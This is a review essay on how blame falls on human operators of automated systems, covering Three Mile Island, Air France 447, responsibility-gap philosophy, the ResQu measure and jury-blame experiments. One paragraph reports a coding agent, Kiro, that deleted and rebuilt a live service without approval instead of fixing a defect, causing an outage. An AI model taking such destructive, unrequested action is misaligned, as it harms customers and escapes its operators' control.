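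These are also the prosecutors' own accounts of their success, and most of the cases involve people flying small aircraft with little automation. The service launched a European network of aviation prosecutors in September 2025, and the accompanying conference included a prosecutor's talk on automation and AI (Dutch Public Prosecution Service, *Kick-off meeting of the European Network of Prosecutors on Aviation Cases*, 2025).

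### Authority over a machine

If a profession insists on the right to overrule a machine, it can hardly disclaim responsibility for how its members use that right. American medical regulators take this view in the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). Doctors must be able to say why they followed an AI recommendation, and following one without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. If they depart from a recommendation, they should record the reason and be ready to defend the decision if the patient comes to harm.

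This is process accountability, but the policy would also hold doctors accountable for "any harms that occur", which is outcome accountability. Doctors cannot tell which standard a board will apply. When an algorithm is too complex to understand, they must still offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how it reached its output, and some will probably give a plausible guess.

Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, objected that the policy would make physicians solely liable. Law360 reported that he thought responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. The policy says "ultimately responsible", not "solely", but the two positions still differ. Ehrenfeld's test requires a factual judgement in each case, while the Federation treats responsibility as part of holding a medical licence.

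The argument is strongest when the operator has real authority. A radiologist can usually reject the software's reading, look again and ask a colleague. A safety driver who gets a warning too late to act on, as in Tempe, has formal authority but cannot use it. Medicine may also be moving toward less human control. The Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) has formed a workgroup on AI regulation, with particular emphasis on tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. If no doctor reviews such a tool's decisions, the boards will need another reason to hold a doctor responsible for them.

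## The argument that operators are blamed for what they could not control

An operator can have formal authority over a machine and an override button, but too little information or time to use them well. After an accident, she takes the blame because she was the nearest person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish based her idea of the moral crumple zone on cases like this. Some philosophers worry about the opposite outcome, in which a machine causes harm and nobody is responsible. Both worries depend on how much control people had, and two engineers at Tel Aviv University have proposed a way to measure an operator's contribution.

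### Praise for the autopilot, blame for the pilot

In 1947 an American military aircraft flew itself from Newfoundland to England, following a program on punched cards. *Time* magazine reported that most of the crew passed the time playing cards and reading. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) compares press reports like this one with the lawsuits that began in the 1950s, when autopilots became standard. The designers of autopilots mostly did not take on more liability as their machines did more of the flying.

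In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aircraft crashed while trying to land in the wake of a large jet. The plaintiff blamed the air traffic controllers, but the court blamed the pilot for not switching on the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), an airliner flew into a mountain. The plaintiff argued that the crew had switched off the autopilot without knowing it, because the switch had no guard. The claim against the manufacturer failed because its manual warned about accidental operation.

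A federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and the "final authority" over it. Certification rules require an autopilot's design to leave the pilot time to correct a malfunction, set at three seconds in cruise and one second on approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported these figures. They call the operator a "liability sponge" who bears liability for actions that many people and machines share.

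The cases give mixed support to the argument that operators are blamed for what they could not control. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a malfunctioning autopilot threw the aircraft into a sudden manoeuvre and injured a passenger. An appeals court overturned a verdict for the airline and required the airline to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. In another case, the manufacturer Piper lost because there was evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned as it disengaged. The pilot in *Klein* could have switched the autopilot on, so his case is a poor example of blame for something beyond an operator's control. It better illustrates how pilots can be blamed for flying without automation, which gives them a motive to defer to it defensively.

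### Three Mile Island

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person with limited control over an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and harms the person.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to release pressure, both as designed. The valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained out. Backup systems started but could not deliver water because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

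The operators could see very little of this. No indicator showed that the valves were closed, and no gauge measured the cooling water level directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Surrounded by alarms, they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

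Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to "human error". A presidential commission found systemic problems and recommended better control-room design, but it also said near the start of its report that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Twenty years later, the journalist Mike Gray said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

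Gray may well be right, in which case the operators intervened too much. But they turned off the pumps because their instruments misled them, and nothing in Elish's account suggests that they acted out of fear of blame. Other people had more control over the causes. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running, and workers had instructions to test valves in a way that cut corners to save money.

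### Air France Flight 447

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had better information. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computer switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, and at more than 30,000 feet they had room to do it.

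The design of the aircraft hid the stall from the pilots. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air eventually reached 41 degrees, so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the reading became valid again and the synthetic voice called out "STALL". The controls also gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

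French investigators listed instrument feedback, training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news coverage focused on the crew. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its report that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish attributes the focus on the pilots partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. This one had done so, which left the pilots as the only component that could have failed. But she accepts that they had enough information to recover. They lacked practice, since the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated Airbuses. "Could not control" is therefore too strong for this case, although the airline and the manufacturer had much more influence over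 the pilots' preparation than the pilots themselves did.

Elish expects moral crumple zones to form immediately after a publicised accident, and in this case blame later extended beyond the pilots. Airbus and Air France were convicted almost 17 years after the crash, following an earlier acquittal.

Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. When a technician typed commands too quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician gave another. The *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in its headline. The press did not blame the technicians, who had no way of knowing about the fault except from patients who felt pain. The operators at Three Mile Island, who knew that something was wrong but not what, were blamed, so having a little control may hurt an operator's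 reputation more than having none.

Elish calls her concept a "provocation" and chose her cases to illustrate it. She doesn't count how often operators are blamed or cleared across accidents, and her evidence of where blame fell is mostly American press coverage. Press coverage is a rough guide to what people believe. Experiments such as *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* measure those beliefs by asking people.

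### The work that prevents accidents

Studies of accidents also leave out the accidents that operators prevented. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, make this criticism of Elish. They argue that the people in a moral crumple zone take the blame after a failure and also correct the system's errors day after day, while the system gets the credit for the resulting reliability. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which extends Elish's term to the operators at Chernobyl, similarly describes workers who have to "repair" technology into their workflow because its built-in rules don't match their professional judgement.

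The criticism matters for anyone judging whether operators intervene too much. Suppose a control-room operator quietly corrects twenty bad settings in a year and makes one unnecessary override that stops production. If the plant investigates only stoppages, its managers will see only the unnecessary override, and the system will appear never to fail. Vehicle testing is less prone to this error because companies such as Waymo review every takeover.

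Medsker and Virmani support the point mainly with research on "ghost work", the hidden labour of people such as data annotators and content moderators. They give no count of corrections by pilots or controllers. One of their examples is a software failure from December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect in a cost-tracking service. It instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad.

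Medsker and Virmani reply that no human could have prevented the failure. This is true of the moment when the agent acted, since it asked nobody for approval. But someone could have restricted its permissions beforehand. Amazon also already required two people to approve changes by human engineers, and could have applied that rule to the agent. Most of this earlier control did not belong to the engineer.

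### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) raises the possibility that nobody has the relevant control at any stage. He starts from the premise that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour. The makers and operators of conventional machines usually can, because the makers fix the behaviour in advance and the operators can learn it. But a learning system keeps changing its behaviour through experience, and Matthias argues that its makers and operators are unable, even in principle, to predict what it will do. He concludes that none of them is responsible for the harm it causes. He thinks society is unlikely to give up such machines and will therefore have to face this gap in responsibility.

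Robert Sparrow's *Killer robots* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons by elimination. Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers who could be responsible for an atrocity committed by a weapon that chooses its own targets. The programmers are hard to blame if they warned of the risks, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less its choices are theirs. The commander ordered its use but did not determine whom it attacked. The weapon itself cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Since nobody can justly be held responsible, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

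Both arguments are weakest in their assumptions about how much foresight responsibility requires. A commander may be unable to predict which building a weapon will hit and still know that it sometimes hits the wrong one. Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that commanders do have control because they decide whether to deploy the weapon, and so can be responsible for what it does. The same reply would apply to a hospital that installs diagnostic software with a known error rate.

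Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, describes responsibility as a flexible set of practices rather than a single test that everyone might fail. These practices include demanding explanations as well as punishing, and he thinks they can be extended to new technology. Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more cautious. He asks those who believe in a responsibility gap to specify when it occurs and explain why it would be bad, and he finds their answers to both questions unsatisfactory.

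In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish gaps in culpability, where nobody deserves blame; moral accountability, where nobody can explain what happened; public accountability, where officials cannot answer to citizens for a system's decisions; and active responsibility, where nobody feels obliged to prevent the next harm. These distinctions are useful for comparing policies. For example, a confidential reporting scheme might hold nobody culpable for a near-collision but still produce a full explanation and give someone the job of fixing the cause.

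John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, welcomes some responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Danaher thinks delegating such a choice to a machine could be worthwhile because it spares people the heavy burden of full responsibility. This is plausible for true dilemmas, but Three Mile Island was not one. Even in the ventilator case, a hospital that delegated the choice would still have to explain why it had only one ventilator.

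Victims can be compensated even when nobody is to blame. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves moral blame, from a liability gap, in which injured people bear their own losses. An insurance fund could pay every victim without settling who, if anyone, deserves blame.

### Too little blame and too much

A responsibility gap occurs when people assign too little responsibility because nobody seems to qualify for it, whereas a moral crumple zone occurs when they assign too much to the wrong person. Three Mile Island had a crumple zone without an obvious gap, since there were managers to hold responsible for the ignored pipe and the careless testing. If a learning system with no operator injures someone in a way nobody could have foreseen, there may be a gap without a crumple zone.

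The two can also occur together. Elish describes operators "absorbing" responsibility when gaps in accountability arise. Blaming the operator is attractive because relatives want an answer, the designers are numerous and far away, and the operator is on video. It makes the gap look closed, although she deserves no more blame than before.

The remedies can therefore work against each other. A regulator worried about gaps might require a named person to approve every decision a system makes. If that person has ten seconds and no independent information, the regulator has created a crumple zone. Medsker and Virmani think many "human in the loop" arrangements do this, because the required approval gives the company a legal defence and the operator only "a checkbox". They recommend giving operators the reasons for each proposed action, time to assess them, and a veto the system cannot bypass.

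### Measuring the operator's share

To tell whether someone is in a crumple zone, one has to know how much control they had, and Elish has no measure of this. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose one based on information theory. They ask how much of the final action remains unpredictable to someone who knows everything the automation did. In their model, that remainder comes from the human. The general formula is:

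Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally carried out. Y₁ to Yₘ are the automation's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. When a system only gives an alarm or stays silent, and the operator has the final word, the formula reduces to:

Resp(X) = H(X | Y) / H(X)

Here X is the operator's action and Y is the system's output. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of the operator's action is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each possible action. It is 1 bit if the operator presses a button at random half the time, and 0 if the operator always presses it.

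H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the operator's action that remains once the system's output is known. It is the average of the entropy of her actions when the alarm sounds and the entropy when it is silent, weighted by how often each happens. It also equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), the entropy of action and output together minus the entropy of the output. (Three of the later papers on the model misprint the last term as H(X).) The operator's share is 0 if the alarm completely determines her action, and 1 if she acts independently of it.

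Suppose a machine is faulty on half of all occasions, and an alarm is right about its condition 99 per cent of the time. The operator's own judgement is independent of the alarm and right 70 per cent of the time, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the alarm sounds and she thinks the machine is fine, the odds are still about 42 to 1 that it is faulty, so a rational operator always follows the alarm. H(X) is 1 bit, because she acts on half of all occasions, but H(X | Y) is 0, because her action can be predicted exactly from the alarm, so her share is 0 ÷ 1 = 0.

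Suppose she wants to look involved and overrules the alarm at random one time in ten. H(X | Y) rises to 0.47 bits and her share rises to 47 per cent, but her error rate also rises, from 1 per cent to nearly 11 per cent. A larger share therefore doesn't indicate better supervision, because a needless override raises it as much as a useful one.

The model assumes stable conditions and ignores time pressure, which was decisive in many of the accidents above. Its calculations for a rational operator also assume that she knows exactly how good the system is. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students sorted intact items from defective ones by the height of a rectangle, with advice from an automated system. Their shares of responsibility were mostly close to the rational level, except when students who could barely tell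 the rectangles apart had a good system to help them. The rational share was then 12 per cent, but theirs averaged 46 per cent, and they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the system.

These students faced no threat of discipline. Douer and Meyer think the students overestimated their own ability. People can evidently override a good system too often without fearing blame, so a study of defensive intervention has to show more than excessive overriding.

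A second experiment, with 30 students, repeated the result and added a system set to avoid missing defects even if it raised many false alarms. It flagged 80 per cent of items, only about half of which were defective. With this system, the students' share rose to 85 per cent, fairly close to the 73 per cent that would have been rational. A manufacturer that makes its alarms oversensitive to avoid blame for a missed fault therefore gives operators a good reason to ignore the alarms.

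### The milk that went down the drain

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. Each of the factory's 30 milk containers has a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty. The operator then presses a button to flush the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full container as empty. If the operator presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

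The factory gets about 3,900 alerts a month, and 99.975 per cent of them are true. Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can instead walk over, climb a ladder and look inside, but if the container is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels. Operators estimated that they could correctly tell from memory, nine times out of ten, whether a container was empty. Even when an operator thinks a container is full, the chance that it is empty is still 99.8 per cent. Checking would then cost about 748 shekels on average and flushing about 11. The rational policy is to flush every time, so the operator's share is zero.

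Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five people at the factory and asked how responsible the operator was. In the first, the operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. One interviewee, a control-room operator, thought he had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The other four, the shift supervisor, the chief financial officer, the quality manager and a production worker, held him fully or almost fully responsible. The three managers were more lenient about the second incident, in which the loss was 2,000 shekels and the alert came at a more plausible time. Because both the loss and the timing differed, it is unclear which mattered.

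In the third incident, the operator doubted a correct alert and went to check it. The quality manager approved. The supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker still held him responsible for the delay, although most of the five thought he had acted correctly. Like the operator in Daeunert's story, he risked blame whether he trusted the system or doubted it.

The managers blamed the operator for the first incident because the supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier, and they thought the operator should have called him. The calculation leaves this option out, since it allows only flushing or climbing the ladder. But calling before every flush would mean about 3,900 calls a month to prevent one loss of 5,040 shekels, so it would save money only if each call cost less than about 1.3 shekels. The managers' advice looks sensible only to someone who already knows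 which alert was false, and as a general rule it would probably waste money.

Douer and colleagues concluded that people assign more responsibility to others than to themselves. They compared one operator's answers with those of four colleagues, and they rightly call the answers anecdotal. They also wrote that their earlier laboratory work found the same tendency, but *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* reports that students rated another person's responsibility about the same as their own.

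*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) provides a better test. In each of 30 pairs of students, one did the sorting task while the other sat behind and watched. Students in both roles gave similar ratings of how responsible the human was, but those doing the task tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system rather than to their own limits, while the observers took too little account of how good the system was. The managers' harshness may therefore come less from a general habit of blaming others than from their position, since they answer for the losses and don't see the thousands of correct alerts.

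### Contribution and duty

A zero share does not prove that an operator did nothing wrong. One operator might read every gauge, think about each alarm and follow it because he agrees, while another follows every alarm without looking up from his phone. Both would have a zero share, although only the first has done the job. Douer and Meyer separate causal responsibility, which their formula measures, from role responsibility, the duties for which an operator answers to others. The operator in Uber's Tempe crash had a duty to watch the road, regardless of her calculated average contribution.

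The score also averages many events, while a disciplinary hearing concerns one. On the dairy's figures, checking a container is worthwhile once the chance that it still holds milk exceeds about 13 per cent. A vague impression that it is full leaves the chance well below that. But milk usually lasts about four hours, so an operator who clearly remembers filling the container himself half an hour ago has much stronger evidence. He should climb the ladder and check. If he flushes the container anyway, his colleagues can fairly blame him, even though his share over the whole month is almost zero.

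An employer cannot make an impossible task fair by writing it into a job description. Douer and Meyer describe a "double bind" in which an operator has a role but not the authority to carry it out. Their measure is more useful for finding such jobs in advance than for judging the operator after an accident. If it gives an operator a share near zero, the employer can give her independent information or stop presenting her as a safeguard. Leaving the job as it is also carries a risk, because Douer and Meyer expect that people who contribute very little may lose motivation or try to be more involved by "interfering more than necessary".

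## Whom jurors and the public blame, and for which choices

Elish drew her pattern of blame from headlines and court cases she chose herself. Psychologists and legal scholars have looked for the same pattern in vignette experiments, in which participants read randomly varied versions of a case and judge the people in it. If two versions differ in only one detail, a reliable difference in judgments comes from that detail. Most of the vignettes involve cars or hospitals, and nearly all end in harm.

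### Two drivers, one of them a machine

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has a primary driver, who steers, and a secondary driver, who watches and corrects mistakes. Either driver can be a person or a machine. When a machine drives and a person watches, the car resembles a Tesla on Autopilot. In one story, the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly swerves into a pedestrian. In the other, the primary driver heads for a pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing. In the early experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death.

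When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a person or a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more, by about 17 points in each of the first two experiments. Those experiments used American volunteers from an online platform.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, lists the average rating for every condition. A person who failed to correct a machine scored 73, almost the same as the 74 for a person who failed to correct another person. The machine scored 57 with a person watching and 68 with a second machine watching. The human supervisor therefore received no extra blame for working with a machine, but the machine received less blame because a person was there. This protects the manufacturer, as Elish feared, though the operator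 is no worse off than she would be beside a careless human driver.

The gap shrank in later experiments, to 11 points among 375 people who read the story as a realistic newspaper article and to 2.6 points among a representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read similar articles. Participants blamed the human more in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups, so the direction of the effect seems reliable, but 2.6 points on a 100-point scale is very small. Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers when both drivers err, and suggested national safety rules as a remedy. Their first two experiments support that prediction much better than their representative sample does.

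Joseph Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* reports a far larger imbalance, which he calls "fumble bias". Thirty participants read sixteen accounts of crashes that happened after a car's AI had handed control to its human driver. They rated fault from 0 (definitely the human) to 100 (definitely the AI), and the average was 12.5. The average was about the same when Avery replaced "the AI" with its developers, and 15.4 when he replaced it with the company that built it.

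The car experiments do not show that participants were wrong. Blaming the driver was reasonable in some accounts, because the driver had been in control for half an hour or more before the crash. Avery's participants also had to divide fault between the human and the AI on a single scale, while Awad's could blame both fully. But participants put most of the fault on the human in all sixteen accounts, including those in which the crash came soon after the handoff.

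Avery's experiment on bail is a better test because it compares an AI with a human adviser. In the story, a judge follows a recommendation to set bail at $40,000, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The defendant cannot pay and spends a long time in jail before the charges are dropped. Half of the 130 participants read that the recommendation came from an AI, and half that it came from a human expert with the same record. Although the judge did the same thing in both versions, participants on average put more of the fault on the judge when the recommendation came from the AI. On a scale where 50 meant equal fault and lower numbers meant more fault for the judge, the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the expert.

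Avery's explanation is that people look to blame someone capable of moral judgement. Participants rated the AI's moral capacity for the task at 18 out of 100, the expert's at 50 and the judge's at 63. They tended to assign more fault to those they rated higher, but the correlation was weak, and Avery did not vary moral capacity independently.

He also tried to correct the bias. In a follow-up with 80 people, half read an added passage explaining that handoffs put the recipient at a disadvantage. They averaged 49.4, close to an even split, while the others averaged 38.3. Because the passage stated the disadvantage outright, some participants may have given the answer it suggested. A defence lawyer could try the same thing with an expert witness, but the other side would also have an expert.

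### Blame without much control

Avery's participants may not have known how hard it is to take over suddenly. Those in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, an experiment at Delft University of Technology, understood at least part of the difficulty. They read about a driver called Robyn, whose car has driven itself well for a long time when it reaches a situation it cannot handle and signals her to take over immediately. She fails, and the car crashes. Each of the 250 participants read one of five versions. In one, Robyn was paying full attention. In the other four, she was distracted for a short or a long time, either by using the entertainment system or by her mind wandering.

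Participants rated Robyn's awareness of the situation about 31 points lower on a 100-point scale when she was distracted, and recognised that this made her less able to take control. Yet those who thought her less able to avoid the crash did not hold her less responsible for it. The researchers estimated that participants assigned her about 65 points more responsibility than the vehicle and 56 more than its manufacturer. Participants held her primarily responsible even when she had been paying full attention. They blamed her as much for daydreaming about dinner, which people don't choose to do, as for looking for a podcast.

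The Delft researchers consider this unreasonable, because responsibility should fall when ability falls. Many of their participants, however, argued in written comments that Robyn had accepted the job of supervising when she chose to drive such a car, and that its manual told her what to expect. Douer and Meyer call this role responsibility. It is a good argument against reading the news at the wheel but a poor one against daydreaming, which the automation encourages by leaving the driver with nothing to do. Four-fifths of the people recruited had never or only rarely driven a partially automated car, so few knew from experience how dull the job is.

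An override button can increase blame even if nobody could have used it in time. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) compared machines with and without a manual mode. *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes one of the study's vignettes, which 136 Norwegians read. In 2035, a fully autonomous car that is safer than human drivers swerves into traffic and severely injures two people. Participants condemned the owner more if the car had a manual mode that the owner had chosen not to use. Manual modes also increased blame in stories about a robot surgeon, software that reads X-rays and an automated stock-picker.

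In a further experiment with 454 Americans, the manual mode increased blame even when the story described the AI as less likely to err than a human. Participants gave the owner a larger causal role and found it easier to imagine how he might have prevented the accident. The second response resembles hindsight bias, because leaving the AI in charge was the safer choice given what the owner knew before the trip.

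Arnestad and colleagues asked 97 Americans to choose between two autonomous cars, one of which had a manual mode and cost 10 per cent more. Most preferred the car with the manual mode, although they had read that the AI drove better than people do. They would thus pay extra for a feature that makes others more likely to blame them.

### When the machine gets more of the blame

One result of the manual-mode experiments seems to contradict the Delft study. Participants held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the human operator with or without a manual mode, though the manual mode narrowed the difference. Peng Liu of Tianjin University and colleagues reported a similar result in 2021 in *Risk Analysis*, the journal of the Society for Risk Analysis. According to the society's *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants tended to blame the automated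 system and its manufacturer more than the person at the wheel.

Much of the contrast between Delft and the manual-mode experiments comes from the difference in the human's job. Robyn had to supervise her car and respond to its prompts. The owner of the car in 2035 had bought a machine that needed no supervision, so he or she broke no duty by leaving it alone. Participants in both studies seem to have asked who failed to do what they were supposed to do.

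This doesn't explain Liu's result so easily, because the release describes semi-autonomous cars whose drivers must be ready to take control at any moment. With these cars, blame may depend more on whose mistake people think caused the crash. In Awad's experiments, when the human driver was on a safe course and the machine swerved into a pedestrian, participants gave the machine 84 points of blame and the human 19. People who see a crash as the car's error could therefore blame the car without contradicting the experiments in which both drivers fail.

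*Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, provides some support for this reading. Its three studies, with 628 participants in total, used stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously. In the first two studies, participants blamed whichever party had violated a norm, and the effect was no stronger for humans than for machines. The extra blame for humans did not appear in these stories, which had no supervisor. The bias in the other experiments may therefore apply to supervisors, whose duty covers the machine's mistakes as well as their own, rather than to humans in general.

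The questions also differ. Arnestad and colleagues asked about liability for the victims' damages as well as moral blame, and participants might reasonably think a company should pay for a crash that was not the owner's fault. However, when Avery asked 35 people separately about fault, blame, cause and legal liability, their answers hardly differed. That sample is too small to show that people never separate the concepts, but the result suggests that wording alone doesn't explain the conflict.

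### Following advice and rejecting it

Whether a doctor accepts or rejects an AI's recommendation, the decision may look bad later. Some legal scholars expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following unusual recommendations, because the law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), using a representative sample of American adults surveyed in March 2020. After excluding people who failed comprehension checks, they had 1,356 participants.

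In the story, a woman with ovarian cancer is treated at a hospital that routinely uses an AI system to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommends either the standard dose of 900 milligrams every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 milligrams. Her physician either accepts the recommendation or rejects it and gives the other dose. The treatment harms her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher score means a lower risk of liability.

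Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They also gave it to 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries weigh testimony from experts hired by each side. The average ratings were as follows.

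| AI's recommendation and physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The published article gives 60.07 for one of the German physicians' averages, an evident misprint for 6.07.)

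In the American results from 2020, a physician who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not. A physician who gave the unusual dose scored 5.09 if the AI had recommended it and 3.87 if it had not. Following the AI's recommendation added 1.22 for either dose, and giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one added 0.68 whether or not the physician followed the AI. Tobia and colleagues call this pattern "follow both", because participants credited the physician for following the AI and, separately, for providing standard care.

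A physician who accepts an AI's recommendation of standard care gets credit both for giving standard care and for following the AI, while one who refuses gets neither. When the AI recommends something unusual, the physician gets credit for only one of these, whether they accept or refuse. Refusing unusual advice therefore gave physicians no extra protection, contrary to what the legal scholars had expected. In 2020, those who refused it even fared slightly worse than those who accepted it, scoring 4.55 against 5.09.

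The same arithmetic holds for American adults in 2023, but with smaller effects of 0.42 points for the AI's support and 0.29 for standard care. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly emphasise that the pattern persisted through three years of rapid change in public attitudes to AI, but the protection a physician gained from following the AI shrank by about two-thirds. The two studies recruited participants through different online panels, so it is unclear whether public opinion changed or only the sample.

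Tacconelli and colleagues also describe accepting and rejecting the unusual advice as "statistically equivalent", but "no large difference" would be a safer description. Their test treats two averages as equivalent if the difference is reliably smaller than half a standard deviation, which is about 0.8 points for the American adults. That margin is wider than the 0.71-point penalty those same adults imposed for rejecting standard advice, which the researchers consider important enough to influence physicians.

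"Follow both" may not describe the German physicians, because the simpler rule "follow the AI" fits their answers about as well. They rated accepting the AI's advice almost identically whether the dose was standard or unusual, and the credit they gave for standard care was not statistically significant. With only 248 physicians, from four university hospitals, the experiment cannot reliably distinguish the two rules.

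In both rejection stories, the physician turned down advice that was correct for this patient. Participants may partly have been punishing the physician for rejecting correct advice, which would be outcome bias. The experiments cannot show how participants would judge a physician who rejected bad advice and then harmed the patient in some other way.

### Radiologists and the second look

Disputes in radiology are often about something the doctor failed to see. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to judge a radiologist whose patient had sued over a missed abnormality. Participants sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed than when both had missed it.

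Information about the software's error rate helped the radiologist. This is reasonable, because if half of a system's flags are false, a good radiologist will dismiss many of them, and a juror who hears only about the one that was right will be misled. Hospitals that keep no record of false flags deprive their radiologists of this defence.

In March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues reported a second experiment, with 282 mock jurors, that varied how many times the radiologist had read the scan. Nearly 75 per cent found a breach of the duty of care after a single reading, compared with 53 per cent after two. Of all the experiments on blame, this one comes closest to showing that jurors reward double-checking. That may be fair, since a second reading can catch a mistake. But radiologists would have a legal reason to read a scan again even when they expected to find nothing new, and the extra reading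 would take time away from other patients.

### Acting wrongly and failing to act

Experiments by Awad and colleagues suggest a different incentive for a driver who supervises a machine. In the 2018 version, participants assigned an average of 87 points of blame to a person who needlessly overrode the car and killed someone, and 73 to a person who failed to override it and let someone die. In the second experiment, the averages were 83 and 70. People judged the needless override more harshly, probably because the car would otherwise have done no harm, whereas a supervisor who fails to act shares the error with the machine.

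A driver in a real car doesn't know in advance which mistake she is about to make, so the probabilities matter too. Suppose sitting still has a 10 in 10,000 chance of killing someone and taking over has a 9 in 10,000 chance. Multiplying these chances by the blame ratings gives a crude measure of expected blame. Over 10,000 such situations, sitting still would bring 10 × 73 = 730 points of blame and taking over 9 × 87 = 783. A driver who cared only about blame would sit still, although taking over is safer. If taking over had an 8 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, it would bring 696 points, and she would make the safer choice. On these figures, fear of public blame would distort only close decisions, and would make the driver slightly too passive.

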